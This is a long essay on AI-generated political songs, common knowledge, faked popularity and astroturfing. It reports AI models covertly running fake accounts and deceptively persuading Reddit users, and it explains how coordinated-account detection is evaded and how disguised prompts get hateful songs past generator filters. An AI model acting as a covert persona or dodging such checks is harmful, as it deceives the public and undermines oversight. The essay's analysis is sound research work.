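Suppose ten tenants of the same landlord all want to march to the town hall, but each will go only if they are sure that at least six others will. An organizer has a song that gives the time and place, and at first sends each tenant a private version with different verses but the same message.

1. Ana hears her song. As far as she knows, nobody else has one, and people without a song wouldn't know about the march. She can't be sure of six others, so she stays home.
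2. The organizer privately sends each tenant a note saying that all ten have songs. Ana now knows that Ben has a song, but not that he got a note. Without a note, Ben is where Ana was in step 1 and will stay home. The same goes for the other eight, so Ana still can't be sure of six.
3. The organizer privately sends each tenant a second note, saying that everyone got the first. Ana now knows that Ben got the first note, but not that he got the second. Without it, he is where she was in step 2 and will stay home, so she does too.

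More notes don't help, however many the organizer sends. People with no notes stay home. If people with *n* notes stay home, someone with *n* + 1 notes also stays home, because the others might have only *n*. So none of the ten tenants marches, even though they all want to and all have the message.

Now suppose the organizer plays one song to all ten in the same room. Ana sees the other nine hear it and knows that all ten can see one another. She has no reason to wonder whether Ben missed it or thinks somebody else did. If she expects the others to march, she can count on nine people, three more than she needs, and each of the others can reason the same way, so all ten can march.

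Even with a shared song, the tenants might not march. If each expected the others to stay home, they would all stay home, and their expectations would prove correct. The song makes the march possible and gives them an obvious plan, but they also need a reason to think the others will follow it. Hearing nine people join in the chorus might give them that reason.

Real people seldom insist on certainty or reason through what others know about what they know. Chwe accepts this, and says that people recognize common knowledge from experience, such as when they make eye contact. He also notes that strong beliefs can replace certainty in the theory. Suppose Ana will march if she sees at least a 90% chance that at least six of the nine others will. If she thinks each is 80% likely to go, independently of the rest, that chance is about 91%, so she goes. If she thinks each is only 50% likely to go,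 it falls to about 25%. Private songs might therefore be enough for ten close friends who already trust each other to turn up, while strangers would have a greater need for a shared song.

The example also assumes that Ana wants to march if the others do. She might prefer to stay home while her neighbours win lower rents for everyone. Knowing that the others will march does nothing to solve this free-rider problem, but some psychologists think that singing together helps.

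### Singing in time

The best-known evidence comes from *Synchrony and Cooperation* (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009), which reports three experiments on groups of three. In the first, 30 people walked around a campus, either in step or normally. They then played a game in which each person picked a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned most if all three picked 7, but anyone who picked above the group's lowest number lost money by doing so. This is a coordination problem much like the tenants' march. In the first round, people who had walked in step picked 5.4 on average and the others 3.6, a very large difference of 1.29 standard deviations. In later rounds the two conditions did not differ significantly.

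In the second experiment, 96 people living in the United States listened to "O Canada" on headphones. Some groups heard the same recording and sang the title words in time with it, and some of these also moved plastic cups to the beat. In other groups, each person heard the anthem at a different tempo, so they sang and moved the cups out of time with one another. A control group held the cups still and read the lyrics silently. In the number game afterward, people who had sung in time picked higher numbers than those who had sung out of time, by 0.58 standard deviations in the first round and 0.74 in the last. Moving the cups did not add to the effect of singing.

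The third experiment tested free-riding. After the same tasks, 105 people received tokens worth 50 cents each if kept, or 25 cents to every member of the group if given up. A group of three earned the most if everyone gave, but each person earned more by keeping. People who had sung in time gave more after the first round and kept giving, while those who had sung out of time gave less as the game went on. The in-time singers also felt more strongly that they were on the same team, by 0.70 standard deviations, though they were no happier.

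The groups that sang out of time are the closest parallel to a movement with personalized anthems, because each member had a different version of one song. They earned about as much as the silent groups in both games, $4.90 against $4.79 in one and $5.79 against $5.96 in the other. Singing different versions apparently did no harm, but the groups that sang in time earned more, $5.57 in the first game and $6.49 in the second.

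*Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (Atwood, Schachner and Mehr, 2022) raises serious doubts about these results. In about three quarters of such studies, the experimenters knew which groups were meant to cooperate and might have treated them differently without realizing it. Two attempts to repeat the third experiment's singing and cup-moving, with experimenters who did not know, found no increase in cooperation, trust or team feeling. Atwood and colleagues also described the walking experiment to 216 people, who correctly guessed that walking in step would make others feel more connected and trusting but no happier, so the experiment's participants may have felt what they expected to feel.

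Pooled studies do not settle whether synchrony bonds people. *The effectiveness of group interpersonal synchrony in young autistic adults’ work environment* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies that found a medium-sized effect on how people felt about and treated their partners. But only nine experiments on behaviour had an experimenter who did not know the condition, and *Beyond unison* (Romero-Naranjo, 2026) reports that their combined effect was indistinguishable from zero, though an effect on attitudes remained. *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect* (Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues, 2023) replied to critics with studies that avoided this problem and still found a link, including some that used puppets with infants and one in virtual reality.

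Moving or singing in time with others probably makes people feel closer, but it is much less certain that it makes them give up money, let alone risk arrest. It hardly matters to a movement if people feel united after singing together only because they expected to, since they still feel united. It would matter more if experimenters unconsciously encouraged the groups they expected to bond, because an organizer can't count on that encouragement.

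Romero-Naranjo suggests that making music together might help for a different reason, because people learn who is reliable by hearing who holds their part when somebody else slips. This would lead them to trust particular members rather than the group as a whole. If this hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is right, the tenants would learn nothing about each other from a finished track played through a loudspeaker. They would have to perform the song themselves, preferably in parts, because a person who stops singing in a unison chorus is easy to miss.

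### What tailoring adds to a political message

Most of the evidence suggests that tailoring does not make political messages much more effective, which weakens the case for giving up a shared song in favor of personalized ones. In an early test, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages fitted to individual readers and found that, on average, these were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews later work in which tailored messages sometimes beat generic ones, but other large studies found little advantage over a good generic prompt.

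The most precise estimate comes from the 2025 conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three kinds of tailoring. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's opinion and reasons for it. The other two also used details such as age, gender and party, one to train the model and the other to train a second model that picked the most persuasive reply. Across all three, tailoring added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a likely range of 0.22 to 0.64. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt, about five times as much.

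In debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of winning its opponent over than human debaters did when it knew some personal details about the opponent. If the human debaters had an even chance, GPT-4's would be about 64%. The figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people without those details, though *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

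Tailoring may matter more on some subjects than on others. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their eight-week chatbot experiment partly because earlier research had found that almost any message could move opinion on it. The same research found that an opinion related to immigration moved clearly only when the messages were microtargeted, meaning fitted to the traits of a small group or a single person. This exception could be important because many of the best-known generated political songs are about immigration.

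These studies mostly measured opinions rather than actions. *Sensed but Not Told* mentions experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

None of these experiments used songs, and tailoring might well do more for a song than for an argument. Someone who hates hardcore will turn off a hardcore anthem within seconds, so matching the style to the listener could determine whether they hear the message at all. This is a guess, as no one has measured whether tailoring extends the reach of political music.

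### One chorus and many verses

A campaign can keep a chorus, face or phrase the same for everyone and vary the rest by language, region or grievance. Generative AI makes these variations easy to produce. An Indian political consultant told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT's translations let him, a North Indian, work in any part of the country. The researchers also came across videos tailored to viewers' caste and occupation, and a globally popular AI image altered to draw attention to Indian concerns.

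People have long adapted shared slogans and songs without AI. Rioters in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century France and Italy often shouted "Viva Maria" ("Long live the Virgin") and then added their own demands. Chwe notes that anyone who heard them knew everybody else could understand at least the first part. The socialist anthem "The Internationale" exists in dozens of languages, all set to one tune, and many versions keep the word "Internationale" in the chorus. A French and a German worker can sing it together, each in their own language, and know they are singing the same song.

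Pictures can vary in the same way. Protesters in Madagascar replaced the straw hat on the *One Piece* skull with a local hat, and the flag was still recognizable. Amelia's purple hair made her recognizable in every setting.

How much of a personalized anthem can vary depends on what the people singing it need from each other. For the ten tenants, every version has to include the march and its time and place. Ana's verses can be about damp walls and Ben's about his rent, but if their verses gave different dates, they would turn up at the town hall on different days even if they shared a chorus.

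The tenants also have to know which part of the song everyone shares. Ana has heard only her own version, so she can't tell whether Ben's has the same chorus or is a different song on the same subject. An organizer could release the chorus publicly first, or use a tune that everyone already knows. Memes largely avoid this problem because supporters post their versions where others can compare them. Music generators now make it possible for a campaign to send each supporter a private version by link, which others can't see to compare.

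For people to sing together, the timing has to match as well. The groups that sang "O Canada" out of time had the same words and tune, and only the tempo differed. A campaign that gave Ana a slow ballad and Ben a hardcore track would have the same problem, even if the words were identical. Small differences may be harmless, since *Beyond perfect synchrony* reports that a shared rhythm can increase people's sense of merging with each other even when they don't move in perfect unison. Translating a song is therefore safer than changing its genre, as long as the translated words fit the original rhythm.

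The fixed part probably has to be simple too. Chwe compares the advertising for two 1975 films. The ads for *Jaws* showed one enormous shark about to eat a swimmer. The ads for *Nashville* showed its 24 characters as a patchwork on the back of a denim jacket, and the film did relatively badly despite excellent reviews. The films differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. But someone who saw the shark could more easily assume that everyone else had noticed the same thing than someone who saw the patchwork.

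The use of a fixed core is well documented in history, but its limits are mostly inferred. Researchers do not seem to have tested how much two versions of a song or symbol can differ before people stop recognizing each other as members of the same movement.

### Tailored invitations to a shared event

Another defense of tailoring is that private songs can bring people to a shared one, even if only the shared song can bind them. Ana receives a song about her damp walls, comes to a tenants' meeting because of it, and learns the song that everyone sings there. Her private song can work without common knowledge because she might act on it alone. Going to a meeting is not very risky, and if only three people turn up she has lost an evening.

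This division of labour is sensible, and parts of it have some support. AI conversations have persuaded people to sign real petitions, so a message can lead to an easy first step, and the loudspeaker experiment suggests that what people learn together is a better basis for taking risks. But tailoring may contribute little to the first step, since it has added so little in most experiments. Doug McAdam's evidence from Freedom Summer also suggests that the people Ana meets could be what keeps her coming back, with or without a song. No study has followed people from a tailored message to a meeting and then to a riskier action, so the full sequence is untested.

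Meeting also lets recruits compare what the campaign told them. If it sent one recruit a song about freezing rents and another, a small landlord, a song about cutting property taxes, both may know the chorus by the end of the first meeting, but they will also have heard the different verses each was sent.

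## Whether faked popularity can start a real following

Recruits can compare verses at a first meeting only if enough of them turn up, and people who expect a low turnout tend to stay at home. An organizer with few supporters may therefore want the campaign to look bigger than it is. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions older versions of this trick, such as claques (people hired to applaud or heckle at the theatre) and shill bidders (who push up auction prices with fake bids). AI-run accounts can applaud a song or promise to attend a march far more cheaply. Whether real people join them depends on how they respond to the apparent number of supporters, and a lasting movement also needs them to stay when the fake supporters disappear.

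### How one fake supporter could start a crowd

The standard model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will march alone, while someone with a threshold of 30 will join only after 30 others have.

Suppose a hundred people will each join a march once a certain number of others are marching, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 marches first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and so on until all hundred are marching. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first person still marches but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two marchers. The two groups have almost identical views, but someone who only counted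 marchers would think that the first group was in revolt and the second had only one dissenter.

If an organizer adds one fake participant to the second town, two people seem to be marching, so both people at 2 join. That makes four, which brings out the people at 3 and 4, and the rest follow in turn until a hundred real people are marching. The organizer can withdraw the fake as soon as the first two have joined, because each of them then has two real companions.

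Other groups are harder to start. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0 to 9, and the other ninety will join only once they see 60 people marching. Ten people march on their own. Adding 49 fake marchers brings the apparent total to 59 and draws no one else, but a fiftieth brings out all ninety. Since organizers can't see anyone's threshold, they can't tell whether one more fake marcher would be enough or whether the effort is futile.

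If the ninety would never march, no number of fakes will move them. Between these extremes, fakes can attract a crowd that disperses when the fakes leave. The table shows what happens with the same ten people and fifty fakes as the number of the other ninety with a threshold of 60 changes. The rest of the ninety would never march.

| People with a threshold of 60 | Real marchers while the fakes are there | Real marchers after the fakes leave |
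|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 | 61 | 61 |
| 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

If there are 51 such people, each has sixty real companions and stays, but if there are only 50, each has 59 and they all go home. A faked crowd can therefore start a real one that lasts, but only where enough people were already willing to join a crowd of that size.

The model also assumes that people believe the fake supporters are real and count each one as a full person. Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer suggests that one friend who is going may matter more than fifty strangers, so fake accounts, which are strangers to everyone, may count for less than the model assumes. The model also leaves out anger. People who learn that the organizers lied to them may raise their thresholds, and the crowd could then collapse even though it no longer needed the fakes.

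Expecting a large crowd can also make people less likely to join it. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed university students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march on July 1, 2016. The day before the march, they told a random subset of the students how many of the others planned to go. Students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, presumably because they felt their own attendance mattered less. The march was a legal annual event, and an organizer who exaggerates the expected turnout for a safe march like this might reduce it. Where a small crowd risks arrest, numbers offer protection, and people may respond in the way Granovetter's model assumes.

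### An online music market

The best experiments on popularity are about songs. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to any song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

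Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, since different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity than when it scattered them across a grid. The best songs, judged by downloads among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

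If a few early downloads can make that much difference by luck, an organizer could try to supply them on purpose. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They let real download counts build up and then, in two worlds, inverted them, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count, the least popular appeared at the top with the highest, and so on.

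For most songs, the false popularity became partly real because people downloaded the songs that seemed popular, but the very best songs recovered. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because the false counts led them to songs they didn't like. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed data from the music market and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. A fake audience can therefore get more people to listen to an anthem, but this doesn't help the organizer if they don't like it.

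### False leads that disappeared

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks the music experiments ended too early. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he argues that a false lead survives only if the share of new people who choose the option is at least as large as the share displayed. Suppose 40% of people would choose song A over song B unprompted, and that showing people a count moves this figure halfway towards the displayed share. A false count of 90% for A would lead 65% of the next listeners to choose it. That is still a majority, but it is less than 90%, so the displayed share falls. Later listeners then choose A less often, and the share keeps falling towards 40%.

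The inverted worlds were behaving this way when the experiment stopped. Of the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places, the swap favoured the worse song in 20, and that song's advantage shrank in all 20. Even the original favourite, at the bottom of the list, got more downloads than its rival from the second half of participants in both worlds (75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other).

To see whether false leads would disappear completely, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between two options, such as pieces of music, wallpapers or imaginary presidential candidates. For most participants, the less-liked option began with a false 93% of the votes. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, and later people chose it less often. In all seven cases, the better-liked option ended up ahead. For music, 40.3% of people who saw the rigged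 count chose the less-liked option, compared with 40.7% of people who saw no count.

Apparent popularity can have weak effects in politics too. Van de Rijt cites an experiment by Helen Margetts and colleagues (2011) in which the share of people willing to sign a petition rose only from 62% to 67% when it appeared to have more than a million signatures instead of fewer than a hundred. In another experiment, crowdfunding projects that received four early donations from the researchers later collected about eight times as many donations as projects that received none, but were no more likely to reach their goals. The projects given four donations also collected about 1.9 times as many as those given one, though that difference could be due to chance.

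This is only partly reassuring, because participants in van de Rijt's main test could always see both options, whereas a social media feed mostly shows people what is already popular. When he let participants see only what two earlier people had chosen, the worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases, one of them the choice of a president. Faked popularity may therefore have more effect through recommendation algorithms than by impressing people directly.

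The other reason is that van de Rijt deliberately left out choices that become more valuable when others make them. A song is just as enjoyable if nobody else downloads it, but a march is less worthwhile if few others come. People deciding whether to attend therefore have a good reason to follow the numbers, even if they would have preferred another cause or day. His results are good evidence about whether people will like a generated anthem, but much weaker evidence about whether they will gather to sing it.

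### AI-written variants of one message

Campaigns can also fake support for an opinion. Fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan told Daepp and colleagues that outright deception was only part of a broader effort to distort how common certain views looked online. The older method is to post the same text from many accounts, but readers may notice the copying. AIPasta avoids this by using AI to vary the wording.

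*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared copied posts with AI rewordings. The researchers collected copied posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election and the other that powerful people had planned the Covid pandemic. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, reword the posts. They then showed 1,200 Americans ten posts about each campaign. Seven of the ten were copies of one message for some people and AI rewordings of it for others, while a control group saw neither.

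Compared with the control group, people who saw the AI rewordings thought that more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim. People who saw the copies did not differ significantly from the control group. The estimated effect of the rewordings was about 1.4 times that of the copies, but this difference was far from significant and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that repetition makes a view look common than that AI rewordings do this better than copies.

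Neither method significantly changed what people believed overall, although the rewordings raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. The copies made people less willing to share the posts, while the rewordings had no significant effect on sharing. People in both groups also rated the posts as very obvious attempts to persuade them, at more than 5 on a six-point scale. Readers can evidently notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still think the view is widely held.

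Granovetter's model depends on that belief, but slightly raising people's estimate of public agreement is much less than getting them to decide to march. The participants saw the posts once and did not have to act on them. The claims were also years old and very familiar. People who knew less about them were more affected, so AIPasta might help a new movement more than it would help these two campaigns.

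### AI participants in a human group

People copy each other's words as well as each other's opinions, and a movement needs some agreement on both. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how groups settle on a way of describing an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, participants described the shape, then saw a randomly chosen partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers varied the share of participants who were really AI agents.

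When agents made up an eighth of the group, they mostly adapted to the humans, and the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. When they made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike, because neither side adapted to the other. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, but using the agents' wording. Humans at first resisted copying partners they took for machines, then gave in as that wording became the norm.

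In Damon Centola's experiment on naming faces, a committed quarter of the group was usually enough to change everyone's mind. Chen and colleagues' agents had no name to promote, which may be why they needed a much larger share of the group, a majority. When agents made up a third of the group and were told to stick to their own wording, they had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less. An organizer who fills a small community with stubborn fake members might therefore divide it before gaining control of it.

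The agents' descriptions were also dull. Human groups said things like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares. This suggests that a swarm might struggle to come up with a good slogan by itself, although these were fairly weak models describing a geometric shape. A campaign could also give its agents a good slogan to begin with.

### The Houston rallies of May 2016

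Fake organizers have drawn real people to a street protest. Heart of Texas, a Facebook page run by the Internet Research Agency, combined Texan pride with calls for secession. It advertised a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" at noon on May 21, 2016, at Houston's Islamic Da'wah Center, which had recently opened with a library and museum. According to The Texas Tribune, a second Russian-run page, United Muslims of America, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time.

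Houston Press counted about a dozen people on the Heart of Texas side, some with Confederate flags, and about 50 facing them across the street. AboutIslam reported 10 and more than 50. The two sides shouted at each other. Ramon Mejia, a Latino Muslim, had driven from Dallas to join the larger group. Senator Richard Burr, who revealed the story at a hearing in November 2017, said the operation had cost about $200.

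The price is alarming, but the episode is weaker evidence than often claimed that outsiders can easily manufacture a protest. Heart of Texas eventually had hundreds of thousands of followers. Even if it had only 100,000 at the time, a dozen protesters would be about one in 8,000. Those who came were also hardly new to the cause. One wore a "White Lives Matter" T-shirt and told a reporter that Texas was under threat.

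The fake rally mobilized its opponents much more effectively than its supporters. It is unclear how many of those opponents had seen the Russian page, because the anti-Muslim rally was public knowledge by then. On May 9, the civil rights group CAIR (2016) had asked the FBI to investigate a comment on the event's page that said someone needed to blow the centre up. Rachel Schneider-Vlachos, a doctoral student who joined the counter-protest, said it was important to show Muslims that people in Houston would stand with them. To join for that reason, she had to believe in the threat, but it didn't matter how many people were on her own side. The threat was partly real, because Texans came to the armed rally even though it was organized from Russia.

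Few people turned out on Travis Street in support of the Texas Facebook page, and neither side is known to have formed a lasting group because of that day. The page kept growing, though, and had collected 5.5 million likes and nearly 5 million shares by the time Facebook closed it in September 2017, according to figures in the Dallas Observer.

Other rallies drew more people. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported in 2019 that some of the agency's rallies attracted few people or none and others hundreds. One of the agency's pages also promoted a march in New York on November 12, 2016, which drew between 5,000 and 10,000 people, according to The Hill. They were protesting against Trump's election four days earlier, and large crowds were already marching in many American cities. The sceptics' point about grievances fits both cases. The agency could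 help by supplying a time and place, but the size of the crowd depended on how many people already wanted to turn out.

### Bought streams

A song's popularity can be faked through artificial streaming, in which automated accounts play a track repeatedly, but this is usually done for money. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with using such accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. They said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties and had spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single song would attract attention.

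Someone who wants to fake a political hit has to direct all the plays to one song, which makes it stand out to the streaming service, and to journalists if it charts. Chart companies also limit how much repeat plays by one listener count. The British chart, for instance, counts at most ten plays of a song per listener per day. Fraud is therefore better suited to earning a little money from each of many songs than to making one song famous, though reaching a small country's national chart or a chart of fast-rising songs takes fewer plays.

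If a fake hit escapes detection, the music-market experiments suggest it will gain real listeners, most of whom will keep it only if they like it. The experiments left out the news coverage and playlist placement that a high chart position also brings. Researchers do not seem to have documented a political song that automated accounts pushed into a chart and real supporters then adopted. Successful fraud would be hard to document, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

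### Real engagement with AI-run accounts

AI companies can observe some covert campaigns directly because the organizers use their models. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its Claude model to run more than a hundred fake political accounts for several clients. The service used Claude to write comments and to decide when an account should like, share or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operators wanted steady, long-term contact more than a big audience, so the lack of a viral post doesn't mean they failed.

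OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes a Chinese operation that tried to fake a public reaction. It used ChatGPT to write dozens of comments attacking a Taiwanese video game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had drawn widespread backlash. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, told NPR that the campaigns in the report had not generally gained more engagement by using AI. Companies can report only the campaigns they detect, and the most successful ones may be harder to detect.

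An unauthorized experiment on Reddit produced much more engagement. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the accounts' comments. Over four months, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, many of them tailored to the gender, age, ethnicity and politics that the AI had inferred from a user's earlier posts. After a public outcry, the experimenters decided not to publish their draft, which reported that the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did.

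The Reddit accounts show that people will talk to machines for months without realizing it. But users of that forum had asked for arguments, and the accounts answered them one at a time, without pretending to be a crowd or asking anyone to join anything. A fake account that can change people's minds may still be unable to get them to attend a meeting, especially as they don't know each other.

### How analysts recognize coordinated accounts

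A single fake account can look ordinary, so analysts look for accounts that behave too much alike. As *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains, the method assumes that genuine users show some individuality. Analysts record what each account posted, shared and liked, and when. They link accounts whose records are unusually similar, then look for clusters in the resulting network.

Timing is one clue to whether accounts are acting independently. If two people each post ten times a day at random moments, they will post in the same minute about twice a month. Two accounts that post in the same minute forty times a month are probably not independent. But real people also react together to events such as a goal or a resignation, so the two accounts must be compared with others that were following the same event.

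Two accounts that repeatedly share the same obscure videos are probably connected, though links to the same newspaper are weak evidence of this. Analysts also check account histories for batches created on the same day and for sudden changes of subject. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes software that looks for abrupt shifts in writing style, which may mean that the owner has sold the account or automated it.

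AI-written text weakens the evidence from shared content most. Most existing methods depend on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied wording or close timing, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), and language models make these signs easy to avoid. Dash and colleagues' rewordings used a vocabulary 44% more varied than the copied posts did. Five programs for detecting AI text correctly classified, on average, between 51% and 64% of the election posts, compared with 50% for guessing. One recognized 99% of the human posts but only 5% of the AI ones.

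The rewordings were only about 7% less similar in meaning, however, so software that compares meanings could still group many of them together. But it would also group in posts from thousands of sincere supporters making the same point in their own words. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not separate the fake posts from the sincere ones, since many real people now ask a chatbot to write their posts.

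Posting times and account histories are more reliable for detecting faked popularity, but they won't remain so indefinitely. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts already vary their posting times and imitate the language of the communities they enter. AI agents can also produce patterns like those of a real campaign without direct human control, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). An account's creation date is harder to fake, but an organizer can let a new account age or buy an old one.

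Published accuracy figures for bot detectors may also be too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points out that researchers often test detectors against randomly chosen users, most of whom post very little. It is much harder to tell a bot from a real person who posts all day, and such people are often a movement's keenest members. The review recommends training detectors on past elections and testing them on current ones, which shows how often they fail once the fake personas change.

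A cluster of similar accounts is also evidence only of coordination, which real movements need. The Dutch students who asked each other to stream Sophie Straat's song would have looked highly coordinated too. To show that a campaign is astroturfing, someone has to find out who controls the accounts, usually from payments, leaked documents or the platform's private login records. That can take a long time. Facebook closed Heart of Texas sixteen months after the Houston rally, whereas the fake marcher in Granovetter's second town had to go undetected only until two people joined.

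## What platforms, lawmakers and opponents can do

Finding out who controls a fake account takes so long that most rules apply to the generated song or picture itself. Suppose a volunteer uses AI to make a song against a new airport runway, labels it "made with AI" and releases it in her own name. Most of the laws in force in December 2026 don't restrict her, because they cover deception or paid advertising, but several music services restrict the song anyway.

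### Refusals by the generator

Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026) ban hate speech, terrorism, credible threats of violence, fake engagement and "deceptive audio presented as real", but not political songs. The *Community Guidelines* (2025) banned misinformation and "fake content" outright. Suno's *Safety Center* now defines false information as deliberately deceptive content, which gives satirists more room because satire often contains false statements that don't deceive anyone.

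Suno's filters are cruder than its rules. The company warns users that a song may not generate if it names a well-known person or contains derogatory terms. If applied strictly, the filters would stop the volunteer from naming the transport minister. But such names evidently get past some generators, given the songs about Charlie Kirk and Jerome Powell.

Hateful requests get through too. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that monitors antisemitism, examined Suno soon after it became popular. Its *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* reports that the program rejected openly hateful prompts but still produced hateful songs for people who disguised their requests. Lopes found much the same among 4chan users in 2024. Companies banned some repeat offenders, but users often tried several services before one produced what they wanted, so stricter enforcement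 by one company may only send them to another.

Video and image generators had similar gaps. ADL's *Innovative AI video generators produce antisemitic, hateful and violent outputs* tested four video generators with 50 hateful prompts, and the strictest, OpenAI's Sora 2, refused 60% of them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* reports that xAI's Grok refused none of the testers' requests to show public figures at a protest. Newer models may refuse more, but a filter for slurs and threats would probably have allowed the Dutch song against asylum centres, since Spotify decided that the finished song broke none of its rules on hatred.

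Udio's block on downloads, which came from a copyright settlement, is the tightest restriction on any generator, and it stops volunteers as effectively as it stops neo-Nazis. Users can't use their songs even in personal content, according to Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025).

### Distributors and streaming services

A music distributor can take a song off every streaming service at once, as DistroKid did with the Dutch song. In October 2026 the music-industry writer Joel Gouveia complained in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that DistroKid was deleting human artists' work in a crackdown on AI songs, and blamed software that can't tell who is human. His complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with Liu and colleagues' tests, in which some detectors misclassified unfamiliar human songs at a high rate.

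Distributors will soon have more reason to check the tracks they deliver. From December 9, the streaming service Tidal will remove every wholly AI-generated track and forbid distributors to deliver more, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026). Tidal says such tracks made up 43% of deliveries over the previous 90 days. It had already labelled these tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, but its head of music said this wasn't enough. He expects to delete 29 million songs and says 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays.

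Other services are more lenient. The table draws mainly on Giella's comparison.

| Service | Rule on AI music | Likely result for the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Badges AI-generated artist identities and leaves them out of recommendations | Her song stays up, and Spotify may recommend it |
| Deezer, Qobuz | Label AI music and keep it out of recommendations | Her song stays up, but few strangers will come across it |
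| Apple Music | Relies on makers to disclose AI use | Her song stays up with a tag |
| YouTube | Requires uploaders to disclose AI use | Her song stays up with a disclosure |
| Bandcamp | Has banned AI songs since January 2026 | Bandcamp removes her song |
| Tidal | Bans wholly AI-generated tracks from December 9, 2026, but allows AI-assisted ones | Depends on how much of the song she made herself |

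Tidal's distinction will be hard to apply. The Dutch maker wrote his own lyrics but generated the music and voice, so a reasonable person could put his songs in either category.

Spotify's "AI Persona" badge is for artists with photorealistic AI-generated identities, who can appeal the label, according to the company's announcement. Someone who uses AI tools but releases music under their own name won't get a badge, as Mixdown's *Spotify rolls out an AI Persona badge for AI-generated artists* points out. The invented rapper Danny Bones and the Irish act Giddymethat, whose artist photo Newell thought looked AI-generated, are obvious candidates. But Spotify is starting with profiles that already have a sizeable audience, so a new persona can find its first listeners without a badge. The rule also seems to leave out cartoon mascots such as Amelia.

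Chart companies can deny a song publicity while leaving it available to listeners. Australia's chart company, ARIA, decided in August 2026 to remove AI-generated tracks from its charts (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*). A similar rule in the Netherlands would have kept the anti-asylum song out of the top five, but it would also have given the song's maker a reason to hide his use of AI.

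### How much extremist audio stays on TikTok

Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, collected posts from the German far right in late August 2024 and checked twice whether they were still online, the second time a little over three months later. Of 65 posts that used the opening of one song, 75% were still accessible. Wieduwilt, in *AI-generated hate songs took 8 of 10 spots*, wrongly applies this figure to extremist audio on TikTok in general, gives the interval as four months after posting, and says the study analysed thousands of clips.

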